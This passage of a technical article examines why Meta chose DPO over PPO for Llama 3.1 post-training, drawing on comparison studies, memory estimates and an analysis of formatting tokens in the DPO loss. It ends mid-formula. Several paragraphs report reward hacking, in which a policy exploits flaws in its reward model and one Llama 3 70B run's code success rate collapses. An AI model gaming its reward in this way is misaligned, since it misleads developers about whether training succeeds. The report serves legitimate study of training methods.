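Meta doesn't say why PPO did worse on this kind of task. One possible reason is that PPO learns from the reward model, which may not detect that a response is 20 words short. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta's generative AI group, argues that reward models trained on preferences can struggle with fine-grained criteria such as whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. But the annotators whose preferences DPO learns from may not count words either, and in that paper's experiment PPO scored slightly higher than DPO on IFEval (0.81 against 0.79).

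### What makes PPO unstable?

PPO trains a model on its own recent output, so an error in one part of the system can affect the data for the next update.

**The value model can be wrong.** Suppose responses to a prompt earn an average reward of 1.5, but the value model predicts 0.5. A response that scores 1.0 is worse than average, yet its advantage is about +0.5 instead of −0.5, so PPO makes it more likely. The value model learns during the run, but the correct predictions keep changing because the policy changes too. DPO avoids this problem because it compares two responses to the same prompt and doesn't need to estimate the policy's average reward on that prompt.

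**The policy can exploit the reward model.** If the reward model scores a kind of response too highly, PPO makes that response more common and rewards it again, so reward hacking can get worse with each batch. Developers who watch only the reward will think the run is succeeding. When Xu, Helenowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B with PPO, its success rate on short programming problems without worked examples in the prompt fell below 1 per cent, which they attribute to severe reward hacking.

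Rejection sampling relies on the same kind of imperfect reward model, but one round of selection can do only limited damage. Picking the best of 30 responses makes no response more than 30 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of at most 3.4), because a response must be among the 30 to be picked. PPO has no such fixed limit, since small increases can add up over hundreds of updates. The KL penalty discourages large shifts, but Meta used a light one for Llama 2-Chat.

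**PPO's results depend on many settings.** Someone running PPO has to choose learning rates for the policy and the value model, the KL coefficient, the clip range, the weighting used to estimate advantages, the batch size, the number of updates per batch and when to stop. For standard DPO, the main choices are $\beta$, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues note that the best batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per prompt often differ between tasks. This makes it harder to choose settings for a general assistant, which has to learn many tasks in one run.

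Tuning can also change which method performs better. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, identified several factors behind PPO's best results and found that, with these in place, PPO could beat DPO in all their tests. But a developer who can do dozens of trial runs with an 8B model may be able to do only a few at 405B. An algorithm that needs careful tuning therefore becomes harder to use as models grow, even if the best settings would work very well.

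Trials that train a small model on simple data may not reveal instability. In *LlamaRL* (2025), a paper on a reinforcement learning system that Meta built later, Wu, Wang and colleagues describe instability as sudden or slow drops in performance during large runs. They say it tends to come from interactions between their training method, which generates and updates at the same time, and factors such as the model's architecture and data mix.

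Meta had to make two changes to the DPO loss to keep training stable, so its experience supports the claim that DPO was easier to stabilise than PPO, but not that it was stable by default.

### How much memory would PPO need at 405B?

Meta didn't publish what resources its PPO runs used, but a rough estimate of memory shows why the number of models matters. Training a large model commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for the weight. The table assumes that all four PPO models have 405 billion parameters.

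| Model | Bytes per parameter | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 6.48 TB | 6.48 TB |
| Value model | 16 | 6.48 TB | None |
| Reference model | 2 | 0.81 TB | 0.81 TB |
| Reward model | 2 | 0.81 TB | None |
| **Total** | | **14.6 TB** | **7.3 TB** |

If the developers compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and store them, DPO needs only 6.5 TB. Meta used Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 GB of memory each, so just holding the models would take at least 183 chips for PPO and 92 for DPO, or 81 for DPO with stored log-probabilities. None of these figures come from Meta, and they leave out the memory needed for intermediate results and for generating text.

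PPO uses two models in training and two frozen ones, while DPO uses one of each, so if all the models are the same size, PPO needs twice as much memory regardless of the number of bytes per parameter. If training took 8 bytes per parameter instead of 16, the totals would be 8.1 TB for PPO and 4.05 TB for DPO.

PPO's memory use depends on the sizes of the models, and developers can make some of them smaller. *LlamaRL* describes PPO training of the 405B model with a reward model of around 8 billion parameters. With a reward model of that size, the estimate for PPO falls only to 13.8 TB, because most of the extra memory goes to the value model. If the value model also had 8 billion parameters, PPO would need 7.4 TB, barely more than DPO. But a small value model might predict rewards less accurately, which would make training noisier.

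Wu and colleagues say PPO at this scale needs at least 512 H100s, which together have about 41 TB of memory, nearly three times the estimate for four full-size models. Much of the difference probably goes to what the estimate leaves out, such as intermediate results of training and memory for generation. Their paper came out about a year after Meta made its choice, so the 512-GPU figure doesn't show what the 2024 runs used. But it suggests that running PPO on the 405B model was a major undertaking even for Meta.

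### Rejection sampling still has to generate responses

Besides its memory demands, PPO requires the policy to produce each batch of responses during training, and in a conventional setup the updates can't start until the whole batch has been generated. A model generates tokens one at a time, and the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory again for each one, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data rather than calculating. Responses also differ in length, so machines that finish early may sit idle until the longest response is done.

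DPO trains on existing preference pairs, so its gradient steps don't generate any text. But the Llama 3.1 post-training loop as a whole still generates a lot of text, because rejection sampling draws 10 to 30 responses for each prompt. Meta also has to train a reward model and run it on all of those responses.

Meta's new loop may even have generated more responses than a PPO run would. Llama 2-Chat's longest PPO runs had 400 iterations of 512 responses, or about 205,000 responses. With 20 responses per prompt, rejection sampling reaches that number after about 10,000 prompts. Meta hasn't said how many prompts it used in each round, and a PPO run for Llama 3.1 might have been much longer than those for Llama 2-Chat.

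However, Meta had used rejection sampling alongside PPO in both earlier recipes, so replacing PPO with DPO removed only the extra generation that PPO had required. The remaining generation was easier to manage because it happened outside the gradient steps. The model doesn't change while rejection sampling runs, so the work can go to whichever machines are free and use a setup designed for generation. Developers can also filter the responses and reuse them in several training runs, whereas PPO's responses become stale after a few updates.

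PagedAttention more than doubled the speed of Meta's rejection sampling by saving memory. As a language model generates text, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The size of this cache often limits how many responses a machine can produce at once. A simple system reserves enough cache for the longest response it allows. If the limit is 2,000 tokens and a response ends after 300, the system wastes 85 per cent of the reserved space. PagedAttention divides the cache into small blocks and assigns more of them as a response grows.

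Sharing the stored prompt between responses is especially useful for rejection sampling. In Meta's SFT data, the average example had about 536 tokens of context, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and a final response of about 310 tokens. Twenty responses with separate caches would need space for about 16,900 tokens. Sharing the context would reduce that by a factor of 2.5, to about 6,700. A machine can then work on more responses at once, so a gain of more than 2× is unsurprising.

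When the system assigns space as needed, responses can grow until the cache is full, and the system then has to move part of the cache elsewhere, which takes time. Meta avoided this by setting a maximum response length and starting a request only if there was enough memory for a response of that length.

The gain is over rejection sampling without PagedAttention, not over PPO. PPO can also use PagedAttention, but it benefits less from sharing a prompt's cache across responses if it generates only one response per prompt, as it did for Llama 2-Chat.

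### Reproducibility and separate teams

In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert quotes another explanation from an unnamed member of the Llama 3 post-training team. This person said that the loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO performed best empirically and "enabled reproducibility". The team could explore separate areas such as coding and maths at the same time and feed the resulting data into the same loop.

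DPO runs are easier to reproduce because their datasets are fixed. If a run goes wrong, the developers can inspect the exact pairs it used, remove some of them and run it again. In PPO, the training data depends on what the policy generates during the run. A small early difference changes later responses and updates, so two runs with nearly the same settings can end up with different models. This makes it harder to tell whether a new batch of maths prompts helped or the improvement was due to chance.

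The ability to work separately probably mattered more for Llama 3 than for Llama 2. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for both, told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that the Llama 2 team had not collected annotations for code, reasoning or multilingual skills. For Llama 3.1, Meta describes special work in seven areas: code, languages other than English, maths and reasoning, long documents, tool use, factuality and steerability (how well developers can control the model's behaviour).

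With the simpler loop, a group working on one of these areas can deliver its results as a dataset. The group working on long documents, for example, added synthetic examples to the SFT data. Meta found that it could then keep using only short examples in DPO without harming performance on long documents, and suspected this was because DPO ran for fewer steps than SFT. If the groups had shared a PPO run instead, each would have needed a reward signal that stayed reliable over hundreds of updates, and a flaw in the reward for code could have damaged the model's other skills.

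Lambert reads the team member's remark as confirmation that teams make such choices mostly for simplicity. He argues that post-training teams are still fairly new and want modular systems. In his view, DPO scales more easily, but online reinforcement learning can ultimately achieve better results. His reading doesn't quite match the remark, because the team member also said that the loop gave the best results. Both could be true, because a team with a fixed deadline can run more experiments with a simpler method and may get a better model that way, even if the more complex method would do better with enough time.

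Scialom says in his interview that RLHF is "so much more scalable" than supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people, costs less and generally leads to better performance. This is not another argument against PPO, though readers could easily mistake it for one. One of the hosts had asked how much of the improvement came from each method, and after checking that the question was about the two kinds of annotation, Scialom gave all the credit to RLHF.

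Scialom's reason is much the same as the one Touvron and colleagues gave for having annotators compare answers instead of writing them. He had planned to collect another 100,000 human-written answers for Llama 2 before the team saw how good the model's own answers were. The team therefore started Llama 3's post-training with answers generated by Llama 2 and used almost no human-written ones.

This is an argument for collecting preferences, which both PPO and DPO learn from. Scialom doesn't compare the two algorithms in the interview.

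### The missing comparison

Meta's strongest claim, that DPO performed better, is also the hardest to assess because Meta didn't publish the PPO configuration it tried, how much it tuned PPO, the scores PPO reached or the compute it used. It also didn't say which model sizes it tested, how large the reward model was, or whether PPO and DPO started from the same checkpoint and used equally recent preference data.

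Tuning effort is especially important. Meta ran DPO in every round and had time to find good settings and fix problems with the loss. If it gave PPO only a few runs, the result would show that DPO was the better choice for a team with limited time, which is a good reason to use it, but would be much weaker evidence of what PPO could have achieved with the same amount of work.

The missing scores also make it hard to reconcile Meta's July account with its April one. In April, Meta credited PPO and DPO together with large gains in reasoning and coding. In July, it said DPO was better overall but singled out only instruction following. Meta's published figures don't rule out the possibility that PPO was competitive on reasoning and code, or even ahead, but lost on enough other tests to be the worse choice for a general assistant.

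*The Perfect Blend*, a Meta paper that appeared two months later, compares PPO with DPO. But it used the 70B pre-trained model from April and mostly open-source data, so it can't show what happened in the Llama 3.1 runs.

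## Do controlled comparisons of PPO and DPO support the choice?

Controlled comparisons only partly support the choice. In 2024, two studies compared carefully tuned PPO with DPO and found that PPO did better, by a wide margin on hard programming problems but by less than a point on average across a broad set of tests. Later work suggests that much of PPO's lead comes from training on fresh responses, and that DPO improves a lot when its preference pairs are fresh too. The quality of the preference data matters more than the choice between the two algorithms. None of these experiments used a model close to the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

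### PPO's lead on code

Three comparisons came out between April and June 2024, just before Meta described the Llama 3.1 recipe. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues compared PPO with offline DPO and iterative DPO, in which a reward model ranked each round's new responses.

The dialogue experiment used the 7B Llama 2 model, trained on about 170,000 human comparisons. A reward model not used in training gave PPO's responses an average score of 0.718, against 0.611 for offline DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO. Iterative DPO closed about 63 per cent of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 36 per cent, iterative DPO won 28 per cent, and the rest were ties.

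On a safety dataset, DPO's results depended heavily on how well the preference pairs matched the model. Offline DPO produced safe responses only 55.4 per cent of the time when the starting model had not seen this kind of data. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe responses raised the rate to 71.8 per cent. Iterative DPO reached 86.7 per cent after one round and 99.7 per cent after two, level with PPO's 99.5 per cent. But its responses were much less helpful than PPO's. After four rounds, iterative DPO scored 2.96 points below a published model on helpfulness, while PPO scored 1.69 points above it.

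DPO did worse on programming. Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of Code Llama, Meta's code model, on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. The table shows the percentage of introductory problems each model solved within five attempts.

| Model size | SFT only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |

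Iterative DPO did worse than SFT alone at every model size. On CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems, the 34B model solved 15.2 per cent after SFT, 22.4 per cent after PPO and 3.2 per cent after iterative DPO. After offline DPO, it wrote meaningless snippets and solved none of the problems.

These results may understate what DPO can do for code. On APPS, the model often failed to produce a correct program in five tries, and Xu and colleagues then used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. In many of the "fresh" pairs, therefore, only the rejected response came from the model. Meta's loop also left less for the model to learn from DPO, because the SFT data included programs that models had revised until they passed.

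The same study also shows that PPO can easily do worse than DPO. With a basic setup and a batch size of 64, PPO reduced the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent, far below iterative DPO's score. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1 per cent, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4. A team that tried only the basic version would have concluded, correctly for its own setup, that DPO performed better. Meta didn't publish its PPO settings, so its result could also be due to a basic setup.

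### Does the algorithm matter more than the data?

Code problems have clear right answers, but Meta was training a general assistant. The closest comparison from 2024 for that purpose is *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues. It started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used the same labelled pairs to train both the DPO model and the reward model for PPO, with up to 60,908 pairs from each of five datasets. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six skills. The starting model scored 56.8.

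| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (several models' responses, rated by GPT-4) | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF (human annotators) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange (votes on a website) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (volunteers) | 54.7 | 55.9 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average and at most 1.2. Changing the data made a much larger difference. DPO with UltraFeedback beat PPO with any of the other four datasets. Across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best data raised instruction following and truthfulness scores by more than 8 points over the starting model.

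The quality of the ratings seemed to matter more than the quality of the responses being rated. Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that had written the responses. Training on 10,000 pairs from the strongest models gave an average score of 57.3, and training on 10,000 from the weakest gave 57.5. This gives a company that pays for its own annotation a reason to spend money on better ratings before spending it on a more complex algorithm.

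PPO was ahead on average, but not in every skill. It led DPO by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where the volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic responses. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average.

Meta had singled out IFEval as a test on which DPO did better, and these results give that claim some indirect support. Ivison and colleagues measured instruction following with IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges responses to open-ended requests. PPO led by only 0.1 points in this category, although it was 3.4 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on the older version. If the three tests count equally, PPO must have trailed by about 3 points or more on IFEval.

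A longer PPO run showed how this can happen. Over three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, while the IFEval score peaked halfway through the first pass and then fell. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so optimising against it raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, but did not keep improving how well the model followed the instructions IFEval tests, such as word limits and bans on commas. In *The Perfect Blend*, however, PPO was slightly ahead on IFEval.

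Ivison and colleagues also repeated part of the comparison on the 8B Llama 3 base model from April 2024. DPO raised the average score from 61.3 to 64.1, while PPO raised it to 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. One sentence in the paper contradicts these scores by giving the opposite ranking. PPO was also fragile. When the prompts included more maths and coding, the average fell to 58.9, below the initial 61.3, and reasoning dropped by 20 points.

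PPO took three days on UltraFeedback, after about ten hours of reward model training, while DPO took nine hours. Generating responses took up more than 95 per cent of PPO's training time. Ivison and colleagues therefore tried generating 512 responses at once and updating on 64 at a time, as Meta had done for Llama 2-Chat. At first this destabilised training, because the value model's stored predictions were out of date. Once they fixed this, training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. That drop is half of PPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback, although it may be partly chance, since the same PPO setup scored 62.2 in their main comparison and 61.7 here.

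### When do fresh responses matter?

Xu and colleagues give a small example of why the age of the training data matters. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model produces A and B half the time each and never produces C. The dataset contains one pair, in which A beats B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of B is zero, even if the policy produces A 10 per cent of the time and C 90 per cent. PPO's KL penalty rules this out because the reference model never produces C.

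The example shows what the loss permits, not what training usually does, and a real language model gives no response a probability of exactly zero. But if the policy does start to produce C, fresh data can correct this, because a new round of sampling will include C and annotators or a reward model can give it a low score.

How much training on fresh samples helps depends on how often the model already gives good responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using tasks in which the reward depended only on the length of the response. In one task, the shortest responses earned the most, and the starting model rarely wrote them. Training on fresh samples gave clearly better results. In another, the best length was close to the average length in the dataset. The age of the samples then made little difference,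 and offline methods did about as well as online ones. This case is the most favourable to offline DPO, because when a model already gives good answers often, training only has to make them more frequent.

Tajwar and colleagues separate two sources of improvement. Fresh sampling lets a model find better responses, while a "negative gradient" directly lowers the probability of bad ones. Rejection sampling uses only fresh sampling, and offline DPO uses only the negative gradient. When they gave DPO fresh samples, it improved faster than PPO and ended up better in the tasks where good responses were rare. They don't claim that DPO with fresh samples would always beat PPO, and they ran this comparison only on the artificial length tasks and an even simpler toy problem.

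Their results make Meta's combination look sensible. Rejection sampling adds better responses to the SFT data, and DPO then lowers the probability of the responses that annotators rejected.

### Comparing freshness and loss directly

In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues came close to varying the loss and the age of the data separately, but they compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) rather than PPO.

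GRPO is a close relative of PPO that has no value model. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes this as the most significant departure from PPO. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G$ responses, and the group's average reward takes the place of the value model's prediction:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The usual version of GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The four scores from the rejection sampling example (0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.8) average 0.45, so the advantages before this division are −0.15, +0.65, −0.85 and +0.35. GRPO makes the responses that scored 1.1 and 0.8 more likely and the other two less likely.

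GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish the parts that helped from the parts that didn't. But it needs much less memory than PPO. In the earlier estimate for a 405B model, removing the value model would cut PPO's 14.6 TB to 8.1 TB, close to DPO's 7.3 TB. The policy still has to generate several responses to each prompt during training.

Lanchantin and colleagues started from the 8B Llama 3.1 assistant, which Meta had already taken through its own SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. They trained separate models for two kinds of task:

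- For maths, a program checked each final answer against a reference. DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect response, chosen at random, and skipped problems on which all the responses were right or all were wrong.

- For open-ended requests, they used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. An 8B reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and the worst.

$s$ is the number of updates between refreshes. GRPO was always fully online. The maths columns show accuracy. The other two show how well responses did against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

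| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | Not reported | Not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
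| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On all four tests, moving DPO from offline to online changed the score three to eight times as much as replacing online DPO with GRPO. Neither loss was consistently better, since online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval and GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard. The two were so close on maths that the difference could be chance.

How often the data needs refreshing varies by test. Refreshing every ten updates was nearly enough on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard it gave only 39 per cent of online training's gain over offline DPO. Coming close to the online result on Arena-Hard required a refresh every five updates. Refreshing every 100 updates was enough for maths but too unstable for open-ended requests.

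This experiment probably makes offline DPO look worse than it would in Meta's loop. For open-ended requests, each run went through the 1,000 prompts about 47 times over 1,500 updates. Offline DPO presumably saw the same pairs each time, while online DPO saw new ones. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, which limits the harm from this repetition, but Meta had far more data and new annotations in every round.

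Online DPO also loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive to Meta. Training sometimes diverged suddenly until the researchers changed an optimiser setting. In some maths runs, responses collapsed to a very short length when the reference model wasn't refreshed too. On open-ended requests, responses tended to grow longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

The choice of reward could hurt performance more than the choice of algorithm. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone cut accuracy on Math500 by 12.4 points, from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent, while offline and online DPO differed by only 5 points. Training on math and open-ended requests together gave 57.3 per cent on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, so a single run could improve both, which matters for a general assistant that has to improve at many tasks at once.

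### Does freshness explain the whole gap?

The experiment has no offline version of GRPO, so it can't show what happens to reinforcement learning when its data is old. *Humanline* (2025), a study of online and offline training, reports that in earlier work PPO trained on static data performed about as well as offline DPO. Earlier studies also found that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with ordinary PPO. Both findings suggest that fresh data matters more than the choice of loss, but that the loss still matters.

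*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares offline DPO with GRPO on a narrow task, where a model has to produce audio settings in a fixed format. Offline DPO lost the format when the KL penalty was weak, while GRPO kept it in every response even with no KL penalty. GRPO sampled the model's own output during training, so any formatting mistake immediately received a reward of −1. Offline DPO only compared the two responses in each pair, so nothing in its training measured how other responses were changing.

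The results of a medical comparison are harder to explain by the use of fresh responses alone. *ProMedical* (2026) reports accuracies of 72.05 per cent for DPO on static pairs, 74.20 per cent for PPO and 76.39 per cent for GRPO, with the same reward signal for all three. It attributes DPO's low score to offline training, but it did not test online DPO, so DPO's loss function could also be responsible. PPO and GRPO both used fresh responses, yet the gap between them was as large as the gap between DPO and PPO. The choice or tuning of an online algorithm can therefore matter as much as the move from offline to online training.

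Xu and colleagues' code results are the strongest evidence against a simple freshness explanation, because iterative DPO did worse than SFT even with nearly perfect feedback. The half-fresh pairs may account for some of this. Their refreshes may also have been too far apart, since Lanchantin and colleagues later got good results in maths with much more frequent ones. Neither study tested online DPO on competition programming, so it is unclear whether freshness would have closed the gap there.

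### Where do Meta's six rounds fall?

Meta's six rounds of iterative DPO are near the offline end of the scale. Dividing the 1,500 updates in Lanchantin and colleagues' open-ended runs into six equal rounds would put 250 updates between refreshes. Their training was already unstable at an interval of 100, but they kept training one model, whereas Meta started again from the pre-trained model in each round.

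Meta's pairs were also less on-policy than this number suggests, because they came from several models, none of which was the newly fine-tuned policy that entered the DPO stage. By contrast, even the offline run in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment began with responses from the model being trained. Many other offline experiments use pairs from unrelated models, as Ivison and colleagues did with UltraFeedback. In any single round, Meta's approach falls between these two kinds of offline training, but over several rounds its data becomes fresher than in either.

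Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested reinforcement learning on a similarly slow schedule. They divided 4,096 updates into four stages and generated all the responses for each stage before its first update. Standard GRPO typically makes about four updates per batch of responses, while theirs made 1,024. Their version matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models they trained on maths, and training was about 1.5 times as fast on average.

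It worked only after Tian and colleagues changed the algorithm. With the usual clip, more and more tokens fell outside the permitted range as the policy moved away from its old responses, so learning levelled off. With a much looser clip, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to low-scoring responses that training kept making less likely even though they were already extremely unlikely. Ignoring those responses kept training stable.

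Training in a few large rounds can therefore work well, at least for maths, if the loss function works with old data. This is encouraging for Meta's schedule, but it also means that Meta could in principle have kept reinforcement learning and run it in rounds. Developers are still exploring options between offline and online training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open model family with a 70B version, compares offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two.

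### Why might 405B be different?

The largest policy in the four main comparisons, the 34B Code Llama, was about a twelfth the size of the 405B model. The only trend with size goes against Meta's choice. On introductory APPS problems, PPO's gain over SFT rose from −0.6 points at 7B to +2.7 at 13B and +5.8 at 34B. If that continued, the gain would be even larger at 405B. But this is one kind of task at three sizes, and the rewards came from running tests rather than from a reward model, which can be wrong.

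Reward models may be a bigger problem at 405B than at smaller scales. Ivison and colleagues got their best PPO results by training a 13B policy with a 70B reward model. The same ratio would require a reward model of about 2.2 trillion parameters for the 405B policy. They also found that performance dropped sharply when they weakened the KL penalty with a 13B reward model, but was less sensitive to the change with the 70B one. A team training its largest model has no larger one to use as a reward model, so it may gain less from PPO and have to tune it more carefully.

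A strong starting point could also favour DPO because the length experiments suggest that fresh sampling matters less when good answers are common. They may already be common when Meta begins DPO, since it has fine-tuned the model on the best of 10 to 30 responses per prompt. Fresh sampling would probably matter more for hard problems that the model rarely solves, which fits PPO's larger lead in code and reasoning.

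These studies also held the data fixed rather than the computing budget. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO and its reward model took about nine times as long to train as DPO and scored 1.2 points higher on the best dataset. Meta needed a reward model for rejection sampling anyway, so its saving would have been smaller. But it could put what it saved into more DPO trials or another round of annotation, and in the same experiments better data raised scores several times as much as PPO did. A proper test of Meta's decision would give both algorithms the same total budget on a very large model and let the DPO team use its savings for more trials or annotation.

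## Why did formatting tokens disrupt DPO, and how did Meta change the loss?

When Meta included formatting tokens in the DPO loss, its models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. Meta suspected that DPO was raising the probability of these tokens in the chosen response while lowering it in the rejected one, so it removed them from the loss. It also added a term that keeps the chosen response probable, because DPO can otherwise reduce its loss while making both responses less likely. Meta published no comparison with and without either change. Separate experiments support the added term, most clearly for maths, but the case for removing the tokens is based mainly on reasoning about the gradient.

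### Llama 3's chat format

A language model processes a conversation as one sequence of tokens, so the sequence has to show who wrote what. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation lists the special tokens that do this. Header tokens enclose the name of a role (system, user, assistant or tool), and termination tokens mark where a message ends.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. The model receives the question between a header naming the user and an end-of-turn token, followed by a header naming the assistant. It then generates "Paris." and another end-of-turn token, which signals to the software running the model that the response is finished.

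When the model needs a tool, such as a web search, it can end its message with an end-of-message token instead. The software then runs the tool and adds the result under a new header, and the model continues. A single turn can therefore contain several messages, with headers and termination tokens in the middle.

A response ends when the model generates the end-of-turn token. The model keeps writing after a complete answer if the token's probability is too low at that point, and cuts the answer short if the probability is too high earlier.

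In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reports that letting header and termination tokens contribute to the DPO loss could cause "tail repetition" or make the model abruptly generate termination tokens. Meta doesn't say how often either problem occurred or at which model sizes. It hypothesizes that they occur because DPO contrasts two responses that share these tokens, so the model has to make the same tokens more and less likely at the same time.

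### The DPO gradient, token by token

To test this explanation, one can look at what a DPO step does to each token. In his lecture, Lambert derives the gradient of the loss for one preference pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}$$

The weight $w$ is $\sigma(-m)$, where the margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios. It measures how far the policy is from ranking the pair correctly. At the start of training $w$ is 0.5. It falls to 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and to 0.12 at a margin of 2, so DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy gets better at separating it.

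The logarithm in this formula is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The gradient therefore splits into one contribution per token:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w \Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t})\Big]$$

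DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected response. Each push has the same weight $\beta w$, whether the token contains the mistake or is a comma ten words later.

### Do the pushes conflict?

If a token has exactly the same text before it in both responses, its two contributions cancel. Suppose the chosen response is "The capital of France is Paris." and the rejected one is "The capital of France is Lyon." The first five words contribute equally to both sums, with opposite signs, so DPO doesn't train them directly. The same is true of a header that begins both responses. Meta's hypothesis can't apply to these tokens, and masking them doesn't change the loss.

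The end-of-turn token is different because it follows "Paris." in one response and "Lyon." in the other. DPO makes stopping more likely after the first and less likely after the second. These are two separate predictions, so a sufficiently flexible model could learn both. But it shouldn't learn to avoid stopping after "Lyon.", because it should stop after a complete answer even if the answer is wrong.

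In practice, training on one text also affects similar texts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 study, measured this for whole responses. A gradient step on one pair raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one but had a negligible effect on an unrelated response. If the same happens with the end-of-turn token, updates that raise its probability after the chosen response will interfere with updates that lower it after the rejected one.

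A simplified calculation shows how. A model's last layer compares a vector that represents the text so far with a vector for each possible next token. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the probabilities of stopping after the chosen and rejected responses, and let $s$ be the similarity of the two text vectors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the vectors are equally long and only the token vectors change, one DPO step changes the score of the end-of-turn token after the chosen response in proportion to

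$$(1 - p_c) - s\,(1 - p_r)$$

The factors $1 - p$ appear because a token whose probability is already near 1 has little room to rise. The model probably represents two finished answers to the same question similarly, so this example uses $s = 0.9$. If the probability of stopping is 0.98 after the chosen response and 0.90 after the rejected one, the result is $0.02 - 0.9 \times 0.10 = -0.07$. Stopping becomes less likely even after the chosen response, and the model may continue and repeat itself.

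Swapping the two probabilities gives $0.10 - 0.018$, or about +0.08, so stopping becomes more likely after both responses. If this effect spreads to places that resemble an ending, such as the end of a paragraph, the model may stop halfway through an answer. The same mechanism could therefore produce both failures that Meta saw, depending on which pairs dominate.

An average response in Meta's preference data has about 284 tokens, and only one is the end-of-turn token. But that token occurs in nearly every response, while most content words occur in only some, so small errors in one direction can add up over training.

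This makes Meta's hypothesis plausible for termination tokens, and for headers that come after the responses have diverged. But repetition could also come from a learning rate that is too high, or from a general fall in the probability of chosen responses that also makes the end-of-turn token less likely. Training with and without masking, and measuring the probability of stopping after finished and unfinished answers, could help distinguish these causes, but Meta doesn't report such a test.

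### What masking removes

Meta masks header and termination tokens in both responses, which means that it leaves them out when it calculates the DPO loss. If $F$ is the set of positions with formatting tokens, the log-ratio of a response becomes

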